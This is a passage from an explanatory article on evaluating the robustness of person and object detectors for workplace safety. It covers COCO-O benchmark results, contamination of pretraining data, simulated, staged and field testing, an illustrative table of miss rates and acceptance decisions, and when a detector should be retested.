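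Four real-time detectors score almost the same on COCO, between 45 and 47, but their COCO-O scores range from 18.8 to 46.2. Their COCO scores therefore give almost no indication of how well they will do on COCO-O. Size does not explain the range either. The DINOv3 backbone has 7 billion weights, but RT-DETR-World-B uses a much smaller related backbone and processes 41 images per second on a modest graphics card.

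Many common detectors still do badly on COCO-O. All five that Zlotnikov and colleagues tested, including YOLO26, lost between 49.6 and 50.8 per cent. In *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026), a version of RT-DETR lost about 69 per cent on the tattoo images and Faster R-CNN lost about 76 per cent. Detectors with similar losses on COCO-O can have different weaknesses. When Zlotnikov and colleagues changed the context of objects in a controlled way, misses rose by 24 per cent for one of the five detectors and by 72 per cent for another.

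Some of the highest effective robustness values likely overstate how robust the detectors are. OWLv2 scores higher on the shifted images than on COCO, although fog and tattoos are unlikely to make objects easier to find. One likely reason is that this version had not trained on COCO, so both sets were new to it, while the baseline in the effective robustness formula comes from older detectors that had trained on COCO. COCO-O images are also less crowded, with about four labelled objects each, compared with about seven in COCO.

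The other version of OWLv2 was trained partly on LVIS, which uses COCO's photographs. It scored 7.9 points higher on COCO but 18.5 points lower on COCO-O. The two versions may differ in other ways, but the result fits the damage from narrow fine-tuning described earlier.

### Has the pretraining already covered the test?

Mao and colleagues warned in 2023 that large pretrained detectors might do well on COCO-O because they had already trained on such pictures. The pretraining data may contain the test images themselves or other images of the same condition.

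Copies of test images in the training data are the easier problem to find. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, compared the embeddings of test images with those of LAION, a collection of about 400 million web images used for pretraining. They counted a pair as near-identical at a similarity of 0.95 or more, and as identical at 0.98 or more. By this rule, 4.59 per cent of COCO's test images were in LAION. A network pretrained on LAION named the object correctly in 67.7 per cent of the ImageNet pictures that had a near-identical match there, and in 53.5 per cent of those without one. The search probably misses many copies, because the 0.95 threshold caught only 16 per cent of the pictures that Ramos and colleagues rotated, cropped or recoloured as a test.

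Removing near-copies of the test images from the training data does not remove every example of the condition being tested. In one study that removed only near-copies, drawings and paintings still made up at least 6.4 per cent of the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) later filtered out drawings, paintings and the like, and trained CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, on 57 million LAION photographs. This model correctly named 17.8 per cent of drawn or painted objects, compared with 39.6 per cent for a version trained on a random LAION sample of the same size.

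These experiments tested image classifiers, but detectors with pretrained backbones probably benefit in the same way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed overlapping test images from their own training collection, but this could not undo what the DINOv3 backbone had already learned.

This is only partly a problem for operators. A detector trained on a million snowy streets will be better in snow, wherever the pictures came from. But a high COCO-O score doesn't show that the detector will also cope with conditions that are rare on the web, such as a masked worker in front of a forklift at night.

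Several checks are possible, depending on what the developer has published:

- **New pictures.** Photographs taken after the pretraining ended, and never put online, cannot be copies. This is the most reliable check, although the pretraining may still have covered the condition.
- **A search of public training data.** Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used most of them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. A similar classifier could estimate how many images show masked people in the dark.
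- **A familiarity score, when the data are secret.** Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP matched each test picture with its correct label before any fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, even the newest methods did well on the closely matched pictures and poorly on the rest. An operator could sort pictures of people by their similarity to the phrase "a photo of a person" and report the least similar ones separately, though nobody seems to have tried this with person detectors.
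- **Deliberate leakage, for the operator's own split.** *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) moved some test images into the training data and trained again. On a clean split, a leak of 10 to 20 per cent raised the scores sharply. On a split that already leaked, they never rose by more than 5 per cent. A small rise can also mean that the detector was already finding nearly everyone.

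### Simulated, staged and field tests

| Test | Main use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Trying thousands of combinations on the same people | The simulation may not match the real condition |
| Staged | Measuring rare or dangerous conditions with the real camera | Volunteers and dummies follow instructions |
| Field | Measuring misses in actual use | Rare conditions take too long to turn up |

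Simulation is useful for finding likely causes of failure, but it can be misleading about which method works best. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) used features from pretrained networks to flag unusual road images. With features from Grounding DINO, the error rate at a fixed sensitivity was at most 2 per cent for simulated fog and 34 to 35 per cent for real rain. Simulation may not be the only cause of this gap, since fog and rain are different conditions. But the ranking of the networks also changed. One network did better than its rivals on simulated fog but had an error rate of 41 per cent in real rain, compared with 17 per cent for another.

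Staged tests, such as the paired mask photographs and the braking tests on a track, use the real camera and let the tester change one thing at a time. They are often the only practical way to measure rare conditions. In the audit of the yard, kneeling workers in balaclavas in the dark made up 1 in every 1,000 people in front of the forklift. Observing 59 of them would mean waiting for about 59,000 people to pass, whereas 59 volunteers could recreate the condition in a few evenings. But volunteers rarely stumble, run back for a dropped glove or step out from behind a lorry unless told to.

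A field test includes the conditions that a staged test leaves out. The detector can run for some weeks without controlling anything while the operator counts its misses. Reviewing only the detector's boxes won't reveal the people it missed, so annotators should label randomly chosen frames without seeing the boxes, or the operator can compare the detector's count with an independent count from a gate. If the miss rate in some common condition is 4 per cent in the staged test but 12 per cent in the field test, the staged test left out something that affects detection.

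### Accept, restrict, collect or add

Suppose the forklift's driver also keeps watch, and the operator has decided that the detector may miss at most 5 per cent of people in any condition. The detector passes only if the upper limit of its miss rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is below 5 per cent. The results are invented. Each row is calculated separately, so the same person may appear in several rows.

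| Condition | People | Missed | Miss rate | Upper limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare face, bright | 400 | 6 | 1.5% | 3% | Accept |
| Mask, bright | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 4% | Accept |
| Mask, dark | 150 | 9 | 6% | 10% | Collect training data |
| Balaclava, dark | 40 | 0 | 0% | 7% | Finish the test |
| Kneeling, dark | 60 | 21 | 35% | 46% | Restrict use or add a sensor |

The detector found all 40 people wearing balaclavas but still didn't pass, because 40 people are too few to rule out a miss rate of 7 per cent. If the plan called for 59 people and only 40 volunteers came, the operator needs to test another 19 people rather than improve the detector.

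If a detector misses masked people in the dark but human annotators can easily find them in the frames, more training images are a sensible remedy. If the annotators can't find them either, the money is better spent on a lamp or a thermal camera.

A restriction works only if something can enforce it. A light meter can slow the forklift when the yard gets too dark, but a rule that slows it when someone kneels would depend on the same detector that misses kneeling people. Reviewing alarms also doesn't reveal missed people. A guard can dismiss false alarms this way, but somebody has to watch the yard itself to find people who didn't set one off.

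After retraining, the operator should test the detector on new people. The old test's results guided the changes, so that test would now be too easy, and it would get easier with each further round of retraining.

### When to test again

A pass applies only to the detector, threshold and camera tested, under the conditions in the test plan. The detector needs a retest after new weights, a different threshold, conversion to 8-bit arithmetic or a supplier update. It also needs one after a new lens, a higher mount, stronger compression or different lamps. Changes among the people being filmed are easier to overlook. Winter coats, new workwear, a mask rule or an added night shift can create combinations that the test didn't cover.

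Other triggers come from the detector's daily use: a single missed person or near miss, a growing gap between the detector's count and the gate's, or more warnings from an image-quality monitor than it gave at installation.

After a software change, the operator can replay the recordings from the last test instead of running a full retest. This takes about an hour and shows whether the new version misses anyone the old one found. After a change of camera or clothing, those recordings are out of date and the operator needs new ones.
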